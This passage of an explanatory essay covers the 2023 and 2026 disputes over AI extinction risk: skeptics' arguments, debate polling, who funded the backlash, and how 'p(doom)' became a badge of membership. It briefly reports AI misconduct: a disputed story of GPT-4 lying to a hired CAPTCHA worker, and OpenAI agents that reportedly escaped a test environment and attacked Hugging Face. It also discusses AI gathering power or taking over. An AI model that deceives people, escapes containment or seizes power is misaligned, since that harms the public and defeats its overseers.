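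LeCun therefore has to rely on designers choosing goals that keep an AI subservient. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought this was the main source of their disagreement. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build such an AI, while Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, argues that LeCun's design would produce one that pursued its own interests with callous disregard for humanity. LeCun's answer about terrorists was that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people. If Byrnes is right, that answer fails too, because it assumes that somebody can make a powerful AI that stays good.

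Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared LeCun's reasoning on the Lex Fridman podcast with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The turbojet comparison depends on recovery being possible, because engineers learned to make jets safe partly by studying crashes.

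Mitchell argued instead that AI systems have no desires or agency, and that people project minds onto anything that talks to them. Her example was a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to block bots) and had lied to him. She found that a human had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. She thought malicious use was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and she expected modern society to be protected by its many layers of institutions and technology.

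She limited her claim in time, telling Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but the motion set no deadline. Byrnes objected that nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years is well within the foreseeable future for anyone planning for climate change or retirement.

Mitchell also called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation, a complaint close to Andreessen's falsifiability challenge. Byrnes answered by imagining a fleet of alien spaceships that astronomers can see approaching Earth. Nobody would call the danger negligible, even without a validated model of what the aliens might do. The analogy shows that a risk can be serious without such a model, but not that AI is such a risk, because the fleet is visible and Mitchell doubted that anything comparable was on its way.

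The speakers also disagreed about the probability. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it as small as the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid. Tegmark took that to mean 1 in 100 million. Byrnes cites an estimate of about 1 in a million per century for natural asteroid and comet impacts, and published lists of p(doom) give LeCun's figure as below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The figures derived from LeCun's remark therefore differ by a factor of 10,000. Mitchell declined to give a number.

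Von Wendt's summary first gave Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt, who described himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, first reported the result as 61% to 39%. The final count was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two-thirds of voters still disagreed with them.

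Munk Debates (2023) also publicised an article under a note that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the figures don't establish that. A three-point swing could mean that 3% of the audience moved towards the skeptics and nobody moved away, or that 20% moved towards them and 17% moved away. Von Wendt also could find no figure for how many people replied to the email vote. Even if 1,000 people picked at random had replied, chance could have shifted the result by about three points in either direction. The vote is therefore poor evidence that either side persuaded anyone.

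### What language models could not do

LeCun and Mitchell both thought language models lacked something essential. LeCun told Griffiths that autoregressive models, which produce text one piece at a time, could not reason or plan, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. Mitchell said that models passively trained on language could not have the knowledge people gain from acting in the world. She also saw no evidence that AI would become autonomous enough to replace people in every part of their work.

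The claims about reasoning and planning have fared badly. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that capabilities are still improving exponentially, most visibly in measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a task an AI can complete. Developers have also begun to use AI to speed up AI development. Today's leading systems are still language models, and they plan and carry out long programming jobs. LeCun's bet runs until June 2028, but he is losing it. He can fairly say that developers have added a great deal to the models of 2023, including long training by trial and error, but most of those additions extended the approach he expected developers to abandon.

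Mitchell's correction of the CAPTCHA story was right about GPT-4 but has little bearing on current systems, which can use the web themselves. Another of her examples is also out of date. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls her showing that ChatGPT couldn't draw a room without an elephant in it, and that its reply stated there was no elephant. He explains that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and couldn't see the result. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into the model, and the problem largely went away. The failure came from how one product was built, so it was weak evidence of what the technology could do.

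This matters more for LeCun's view of the risk than for Mitchell's. He told Griffiths that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe", but that this didn't worry him because they would never reach human-level intelligence and something more controllable would replace them. Anyone who agrees that the models are intrinsically unsafe but now rejects his forecast has a reason to be more worried than he was. But the models have also turned out easier to steer than "intrinsically unsafe" suggests. LeCun hasn't changed his position, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, which learns to predict how the world behaves.

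### Who gains from fear of extinction

Ng's best-known argument in 2023 resembled Andreessen's point about bootleggers. In October, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so were creating fear of human extinction to help their lobbyists. Mitchell made a milder version of the point when she told Griffiths that it was "great marketing" to say your AI could destroy humanity.

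Hinton replied that his resignation from Google didn't fit the idea that big companies had invented the threat. Bengio, a university professor, doesn't fit it either. Ng's argument is more convincing as a warning about who might exploit the fear than as an explanation of where it came from.

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that accelerationists still accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. But it also describes Andreessen and his allies lavishly funding political action committees that back pro-AI politicians, and Anthropic raising money to match them. Companies now spend heavily on both sides, so we can't judge which side is right by looking at financial motives. Ng continued to oppose rules for large models, and in 2024 he campaigned against a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on their developers. He wanted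 governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two younger machine learning researchers, engaged much more closely with the technical case for doom. Their late 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Oregon State University's profile of Pope, *The conscience of AI*, gives his estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%.

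Their central argument is that a neural network is a white box. Parents and teachers can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they depend on example, reward and punishment. AI developers can read and change every number in a network. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) explains how they use this access in training, through a procedure called gradient descent:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

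Here w stands for all the network's weights, and L(w) measures the network's error on the training examples. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and developers repeat it many times. Belrose argues that an AI could hardly hide a plan to kill people from this process, because the calculation includes everything that happens inside the network.

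Access alone isn't enough to establish Belrose's conclusion. The gradient depends only on how the weights affect L. A plan that has no effect on the AI's behaviour in training has no effect on L, so the gradient doesn't push against it. Belrose therefore adds the premise that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and argues that a secret murder plot is extra machinery that earns no reward. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which solutions training tends to find, and it needs its own evidence.

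Byrnes's main complaint in *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* is that their essay treats current language models as a guide to all future AI. He argued that people can secretly want something for years without learning to stop wanting it, so an AI that learned more like a brain might do the same. Belrose replied in the comments that the essay's argument covers any AI that developers align by adjusting its weights directly. Byrnes also thought that 1% was too low even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody might not use it.

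Pope and Belrose expected controllable AIs to help control the next generation, which would help control the one after, and so on up to very high levels of ability. How reassuring this is depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover has a 1% chance of failing permanently. After 20 handovers, the chance that at least one has failed is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance below 1%, each handover would have to fail less than about once in 2,000 attempts. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* raises the related concern that techniques for shaping systems less capable than people may not work on more capable ones.

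Of the skeptical arguments made in 2023, this one has held up best so far. According to Windows on Theory, more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their makers' rules, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes misalignment from pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, as increasingly unlikely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

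The hardest part remains untested. Hubinger still worries about training AI by trial and error on long tasks that involve influencing the world, because such tasks may reward gathering resources and power. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* argues that much of our trust in today's well-behaved models comes from the fact that they couldn't seize power if they tried. Their good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of how a system that could seize power would behave.

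Belrose opposed a pause, but largely for safety reasons. She thought almost all the danger of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in ability, which would leave researchers no time to correct mistakes. A pause could cause such a jump. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade, and developers could use all of it at once when the pause ended. In terms of the lives-lost calculation, she thought f, the share of the risk that a delay removes, was negative. She also feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. The editor who ran Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* as a guest post introduced her as someone with "significant concerns about risks from AI".

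### Critics of both sides

Another group of critics dismissed the risk of extinction but wanted much tighter control of AI companies. Two of the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist. They co-wrote a paper on the dangers of language models, and Google forced Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over it. They responded to the pause letter within days, saying that it fed the hype about AI by dwelling on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They asked for regulation that would force companies to disclose how they built their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

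Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that the movements' ideas have roots in eugenics. On this view, doomers and accelerationists are rivals within one tradition, since both expect artificial general intelligence to determine humanity's future and disagree mainly about whether that will go well.

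*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the replies from safety researchers. They say that these critics often use insults in place of arguments, that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that someone can reject all seven movements and still have good reason to prevent a catastrophe. The critics' dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect" has held up as badly as LeCun's forecast. Their complaints about labour, data and power have held up better, because none of them depends on AI being weak. Bender hasn't softened her position, and in 2025 she published a book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*.

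Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about probability. The safety researchers expect uncontrollable AI to become possible eventually, while their critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Yet both groups distrust the companies' assurances and support many of the same rules.

### A low p(doom) and a wish to go faster

Setting each person's estimate beside their views on policy shows how loosely the two went together in 2023.

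| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | About that of an asteroid wiping us out | Opposed limits on research, favoured open-source AI |
| Ng | No figure | Regulate uses, leave the technology alone |
| Mitchell | Declined to give one | "Very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI |
| Belrose and Pope | About 1% | Belrose opposed a pause, partly because it would add to the risk |
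| Gebru and Bender | Rejected the scenario | Much stricter rules for AI companies |
| Byrnes | Above 50% within 30 years | Weakly against banning large training runs |

Belrose's and Byrnes's estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least 50, but both opposed halting the largest projects. Mitchell and LeCun argued the same side of a debate but disagreed about regulation. LeCun came closest to the accelerationists, since he thought too much caution would stifle innovation. But unlike Andreessen, who regrets the retreat from nuclear power, he approved of abandoning technologies that prove too dangerous.

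Many people still assume that anyone who gives a low estimate of the risk wants AI development to go faster. Byrnes complained that the public often hears "X is a big problem" as a demand that the government ban X, and the same habit leads people to hear "X is not a big problem" as a demand to hurry. A commenter on his post described his own side as "anti-doomerism/accelerationism", as if the two were a single position. In September 2026 eNCA still placed LeCun under the heading "Build, build, build", though the only view of his it mentioned was that the warnings of extinction are overblown.

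## Was the reaction spontaneous or organised?

Some of the people who opposed the alarm over AI stood to lose money if governments acted on it. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, and LeCun worked for one of the largest. The opposition of 2023 can therefore look like a campaign by businesses to protect themselves. It can also look like a counter-cascade, in which people who had kept quiet about their doubts found they could voice them. Both may have contributed, and it is hard to judge how much each did.

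### Two early warnings

Years before ChatGPT, some researchers expected AI risk to become political. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, counted this among the dangers of AI, because people who can't discuss a risk sensibly are less likely to avert it. They were thinking of climate change, on which Americans' beliefs closely follow their party. They also warned that listeners who hear too many unreasonable fears will stop taking the subject seriously.

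Critch and Krueger noted that Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had made the point about politics in 2018. Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised skepticism, which has another aim, such as keeping regulators away. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s only had to persuade people that the science was unsettled, not prove that cigarettes were safe.

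Baum thought superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) would suit this strategy well. Large companies might profit from it, nobody could settle the question in advance, and many computer scientists already had sincere doubts that a company could use. He also noted that a company might instead profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their green credentials.

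In 2018 he found only hints of this. Skeptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and they rarely attacked their opponents' characters. One skeptic quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised.

Baum's point about borrowed doubts makes the events of 2023 hard to interpret. A sincere skeptic and a paid one can use the same words, so readers can't tell them apart by their arguments. Better evidence comes from who had money at stake, when they spent it, and who repeated whose arguments.

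### The money behind the opposition

By the end of 2023, a16z had a large financial stake in AI. It had invested in the chatbot company Character.AI and in Replit, whose head, Masad, had joined Andreessen in the March Space. In December it led a large funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open models. That same month Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder, announced that the firm would start donating to politicians based solely on whether they supported technology.

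Dedicated political organisations came later. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes AI regulation, started work in Washington in 2024. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, followed in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

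E/acc and both of Andreessen's manifestos came before his firm, a16z, made its political pledge, which counts against the idea that political money created the opposition. But a16z could still have been campaigning in 2023. It hardly needed a committee, because Andreessen was famous, gave interviews freely and could publish on the firm's website.

#### Andreessen on availability entrepreneurs

Andreessen also understood how cascades work. He recommended Kuran and Sunstein's article on Twitter on 5 April 2022, a month before e/acc began, and later wrote *Availability Cascades*, a blog post about it. The post was out by 8 March 2023, when *Progress links and tweets, 2023-03-08* (jasoncrawford, 2023) announced that Andreessen was blogging again and quoted his prediction that life would never again be so placid. GPT-4 came out six days after that announcement, and the pause letter came out two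 weeks after it.

In the post, pmarca calls the article the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. He counts politicians, activists, professors and nonprofits as availability entrepreneurs, and says that the news media spread the cascades they start. He adds start-up founders, whose purpose is to set off a cascade around their company and its product, and writes that being good at marketing means being good at this. He also includes himself, because he says he wrote the post to spark "an availability cascade about availability cascades".

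Andreessen's post doesn't mention AI, and he wrote it before the alarm he is supposed to have been countering. It shows that he knew the technique and saw nothing shameful in using it, but not that he used it against the doomers. The best evidence on that question is what he did next. On 11 March he urged his Twitter followers to listen to *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (Torenberg, 2023), a podcast episode with Jezos and bayeslord. Three months later he published his own essay. Both times, he was an investor with a financial interest, enlarging the audience for a movement that other people had started.

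### What the money doesn't explain

The founders of e/acc were making late-night jokes for a handful of listeners, so they don't look like hired advocates. Verdon had a commercial interest through Extropic, but he posted under a pseudonym, so for more than a year his jokes didn't advertise the company.

Developers of open models had a more practical reason to object. After the weights of LLaMA leaked in March 2023, hobbyists and small firms could run and modify a capable model on their own machines. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Developers who publish a model's weights can't recall them or control how others use them, so they could hardly comply with a licence that made them answerable for later misuse. They had reason to oppose such a licence without being paid to. At the end of October, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the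 Firefox browser, published a statement defending openness in AI, which LeCun and Ng signed.

These developers also had an interest in the outcome, but that does not mean they were part of a campaign. Many people who each fear for their own project may protest in the same month without anyone organising them. A reaction can also be partly spontaneous and partly organised. With the Mozilla statement, an organisation gathered scattered worries into a public list of names, as the Center for AI Safety had done for the other side in May.

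Other critics had no obvious connection to either group. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, published a commentary arguing that AI was a more gradual development than many people supposed, and that the most impressive discoveries credited to it depended on scientists who had recast old problems in a form AI could handle. That argument has held up poorly, but it did not draw on e/acc.

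### The alarm of September 2026

The first alarm can be compared with a second, raised more than three years later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

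*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's seven-post thread had 169 million views within five days. That was 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

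Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
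3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

This sequence looks like a cascade. One person spoke out at some personal sacrifice, a colleague publicly agreed, and within a week the heads of rival companies were saying similar things. But more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea of pacing in July, so many of those who spoke in September probably already held their opinions.

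But Amodei also pointed to evidence that had nothing to do with Coxon. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. As with Hinton in 2023, at least part of the alarm was a response to what the systems had done. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

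### The backlash

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that within days David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked the alarm to the coming midterm elections and to the threat open-source AI posed to the leading companies.

On 14 September Trump published six posts on the subject. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and describing the fear that AI would destroy the world as even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia. He called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on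 stage at the *All-In* conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that robots would not take over.

Baum's apologetic skeptic of 2018 is from a different period. Trump also did what Critch and Krueger had feared. He grouped extinction from AI with other accusations and warnings that his supporters already rejected, so they could dismiss the risk without hearing any argument about AI. Basu thinks Trump was attaching his own grievances to a story that was already spreading among his allies in Silicon Valley. If so, we can trace one step in how the story spread, from Sacks and his friends to the president.

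### What 10,000 tweets can show

The most detailed attempt to find out who was behind the backlash is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September. Johnston used AI tools to help search Twitter for chosen keywords, collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR doesn't deserve trust, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but each became much more common straight after Coxon's resignation.

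Johnston concludes that a network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to produce and spread the backlash. He names Leading the Future, Alliance for the Future, a16z, the *All-In* podcast and the advocacy group Innovation Council Action. He calls Alliance for the Future a "dark-money" group, meaning one that doesn't disclose its donors.

Johnston has good evidence that interested parties were prominent in the backlash, so it was not a purely popular uprising. His evidence is much weaker on how large their share was. He chose keywords that would find these attacks and then studied accounts that made them, so we can't tell from his sample what proportion of all hostile posts came from people with ties to the industry.

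The sudden rise in attacks is also hard to interpret because people were talking about AI much more that week. Johnston cites polling which suggests that public attention to AI grew more in a week than in the previous year. Suppose that 1% of posts about AI attack effective altruists, and that the number of posts about AI rises from 100,000 a day to a million. The attacks then rise from 1,000 a day to 10,000, even though the people posting are no more hostile on average than before. Johnston would need to compare the number of attacks with the total number of posts about AI to show that opinion had hardened or that somebody had organised the attacks.

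Ties don't prove coordination either. Someone who works for a16z may post against regulation because a manager asked her to, because she believes what she posts, or because her friends are all doing it. Shared wording would be better evidence. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) had pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Those posts make a paid campaign more plausible, but the bill was about chip exports rather than extinction risk.

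Johnston isn't neutral either. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025. This is a reason to check his choices, but not to reject his findings. He also reports facts that don't suit his case. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

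These outsiders are the best evidence in his study for a cascade, since a campaign becomes a cascade only when people outside it repeat its message. But some of them may not have been repeating it. Stewartson's complaint resembles the one Gebru and Bender made in 2023, and he could easily have reached it without help from Sacks or a16z.

### The counter-charge

Accelerationists say it was the alarm that was organised. Sacks has described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that includes former Biden administration officials. He had made a similar accusation a year before Coxon resigned. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt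 to intimidate them.

The reaction was partly organised. Nonprofits organised both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million before the center published the statement. Open Philanthropy also supported a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices, where some of them worked on AI policy. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to bring AI risk to the public's attention, and that they deserve the same skepticism as any other powerful interest.

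Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei but not an accelerationist, raises the question of profit in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

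Money can explain why organisations had a letter or statement ready when the public became interested, but not why Coxon gave up a career in the industry or why Hinton left Google. The accelerationists also disagreed about the motive for seeking regulation. Andreessen said that the supporters he called "bootleggers" want it because it will protect them from competitors, whereas Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the effect, the companies that asked for rules were not doing it for profit.

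### What the two episodes have in common

In both 2023 and 2026, the alarm enlarged an opposition that already existed and influenced what the opponents said. Andreessen wrote his June 2023 essay in reply to the alarm, and the attacks on METR in 2026 probably increased because Amodei had just proposed giving METR a larger role. Independent opinions about AI would not have followed the other side's moves so closely.

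People also passed the message on in both years, which is the self-reinforcing part of a counter-cascade. Andreessen and other company founders spread the e/acc message in 2023, and in 2026 the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

There is less evidence that people were revealing doubts they had been afraid to express. The order of events in 2023 fits that idea, since pseudonymous jokers spoke first, then a billionaire, and then founders with more to lose. But in 2026 the president and his advisers were among the first to speak, and they risked nothing with their own supporters. The people who did take a risk that September were mostly on the other side. Amodei, at least, did not back down after the attacks on him. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, proposed principles for AI legislation.

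The clearest difference between 2023 and 2026 is how organised the opponents were. In 2023 they found their slogans first and built their political groups afterwards, with Andreessen as the main link between the two. By September 2026 the groups, money and White House allies were already in place, which helps to explain why the response took less than a week, when in 2023 it had taken months.

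## How did a stated probability become a badge of membership?

When the alarm of September 2026 began, its opponents already had the word "doomer" for the people raising it. The word had entered general news three years earlier, and by then many people who followed AI also expected one another to have a p(doom).

The term "p(doom)" predates the 2023 split. Its earliest traced use is in a 2010 LessWrong comment by Tim Tyler, who warned anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" against consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money to save the world. He meant the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, so the term first appeared alongside an accusation about motives. By late 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was using it seriously in a published discussion with the institute's staff, and it spread widely after ChatGPT's release.

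### How a forecast turns into a signal

A p(doom) is a single figure that sums up guesses about when powerful AI systems will arrive, what might go wrong and how governments would respond. It fits in a headline, but people who repeat it often drop its conditions. In the month when Christiano published his careful estimates of 20% and 46%, he said in an interview that there was maybe a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the 50/50. People also drop the conditions from low estimates. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a television interview that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) includes the date, but Fortune's one-line summary of that article mentions a 0% chance of "AI doomsday" without the date.

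A single figure also lets people compare themselves with others, even if each person answered a different question. A reader who sees Aaronson's 2% and Yudkowsky's 90% in the same list can decide where she belongs between them.

People then attached labels to the ends of the scale. "Doomer" resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss the attitudes of the old. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, "decel" is presumably a play on "incel", a word for men who resent their lack of a sexual partner. "Safetycel", for someone who puts safety first, has the same ending.

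Accelerationists gave those names to other people but chose "e/acc" for themselves. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, counted at least seven offshoots of the tag. She quotes Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory and compared such tags to listing one's college in a profile. Thelot thought they appealed to people in technology partly because they supplied "a common enemy". People worried about AI risk had no tag they liked as much, and few called themselves doomers, but stating a high p(doom) could also show which group they belonged to.

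Listeners can infer a speaker's camp from a stated probability even when every speaker means it as a sincere forecast. Suppose a conference has 100 doomers and 100 accelerationists, and 90 of the doomers but only 10 of the accelerationists put p(doom) above 10%. A listener who guesses "doomer" on hearing a figure above 10% will be right nine times in ten. Once speakers know that listeners make this guess, they have a reason to consider how a figure will sound before they state it.

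### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Quillette (2023) describes a board of three founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call without Brockman. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the board suggested in its public statement that Altman had been "less than candid" with it, but did not say about what.

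Outsiders offered another explanation, based on Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism. In what Quillette calls the "more lurid accounts", the decelerationists had used their 4–2 majority to vote out the accelerationists. The Independent reported that eight hours after the firing, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis posted, "We really are at war now", and blamed doomers.

The best-known accelerationists reacted in the same way. Lichtenberg (2023) collected their posts from that weekend in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and reposted a thread that traced back to Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company". Beff Jezos replied that infiltration had always been the doomers' plan, and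 advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". These posts threatened the standing and careers of anyone with the wrong associations, whether or not they had any part in the firing.

Journalists also needed an explanation, which the board did not offer. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* says that rumours filled the gap, and that one of the loudest was of a fight between effective altruists and e/accs. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a split between "doomers" and "boomers", who play down the fear of an apocalypse. The Daily Beast blamed "AI doomerism" in its headline. Lichtenberg wrote that the tension between accelerationists and doomers was built into OpenAI's structure, but acknowledged that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted. Citation Needed's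 *Effective obfuscation* says that "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream with these events. By late December, Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023) was describing Silicon Valley as divided into accelerationists and decels.

Several facts don't fit this story well. Sutskever, who many people thought had led the coup, soon expressed regret and signed a letter calling on the board to resign. The technology journalist Kara Swisher saw the conflict as one between OpenAI's profit-making and nonprofit sides, The Daily Beast reported. A source told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to leave unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset", but this is one person's guess about hundreds of colleagues, who could also have wanted Altman back because they liked working for him or owned shares. An outside law firm's review, whose conclusions OpenAI announced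 in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

Calling Emmett Shear, the OpenAI board's choice of interim chief executive, simply a doomer would have misled people about most of his views on technology. In an August post that Dazed reproduced, he had described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. He had also put his p(doom) at 5–50% earlier that year.

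### Objections from the worried

Some people who feared an AI catastrophe wanted their own side to stop using the phrase "p(doom)". Isaac King argued that it had become a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to a group, and that outsiders found it easy to mock. Some people worried about AI used a high number as a greeting or a sign of membership, and he thought this corrupted discussion of the real probability. He also thought it encouraged people to see doomers as one group, so that a bad argument from one discredited the rest.

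King also objected to p(doom) on tactical grounds. When he argued about it with e/accs, they often said the number was made up, and the conversation turned into a quarrel about what probability means. Campaigners had persuaded the public to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without relying on a single probability. He recommended ordinary language for a general audience, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". Coxon used almost the same words when he resigned in 2026. King described his case as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is a participant's impression of how people used the number and isn't based on a count.

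One reader objected that the belief marks the group far more strongly than the phrase does. Someone who says that AI may well kill everybody has shown which group he belongs to, whether or not he gives a percentage. King replied that most people react more to familiar phrases than to ideas. Plenty of people reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities, and he hoped that others could reject "doomer" and still think AI was dangerous. I expect both effects operate, but the reaction to phrases matters only for listeners who have not yet heard the belief.

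One critic raised a separate objection to the word "doomer," based on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. The critic argued that new evidence can change a belief like "I think extinction is likely, given the evidence I've seen," but that someone who identifies as a doomer would have to leave a group of friends to change her mind. He had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but when he asked a few people at a party, they gave other definitions.

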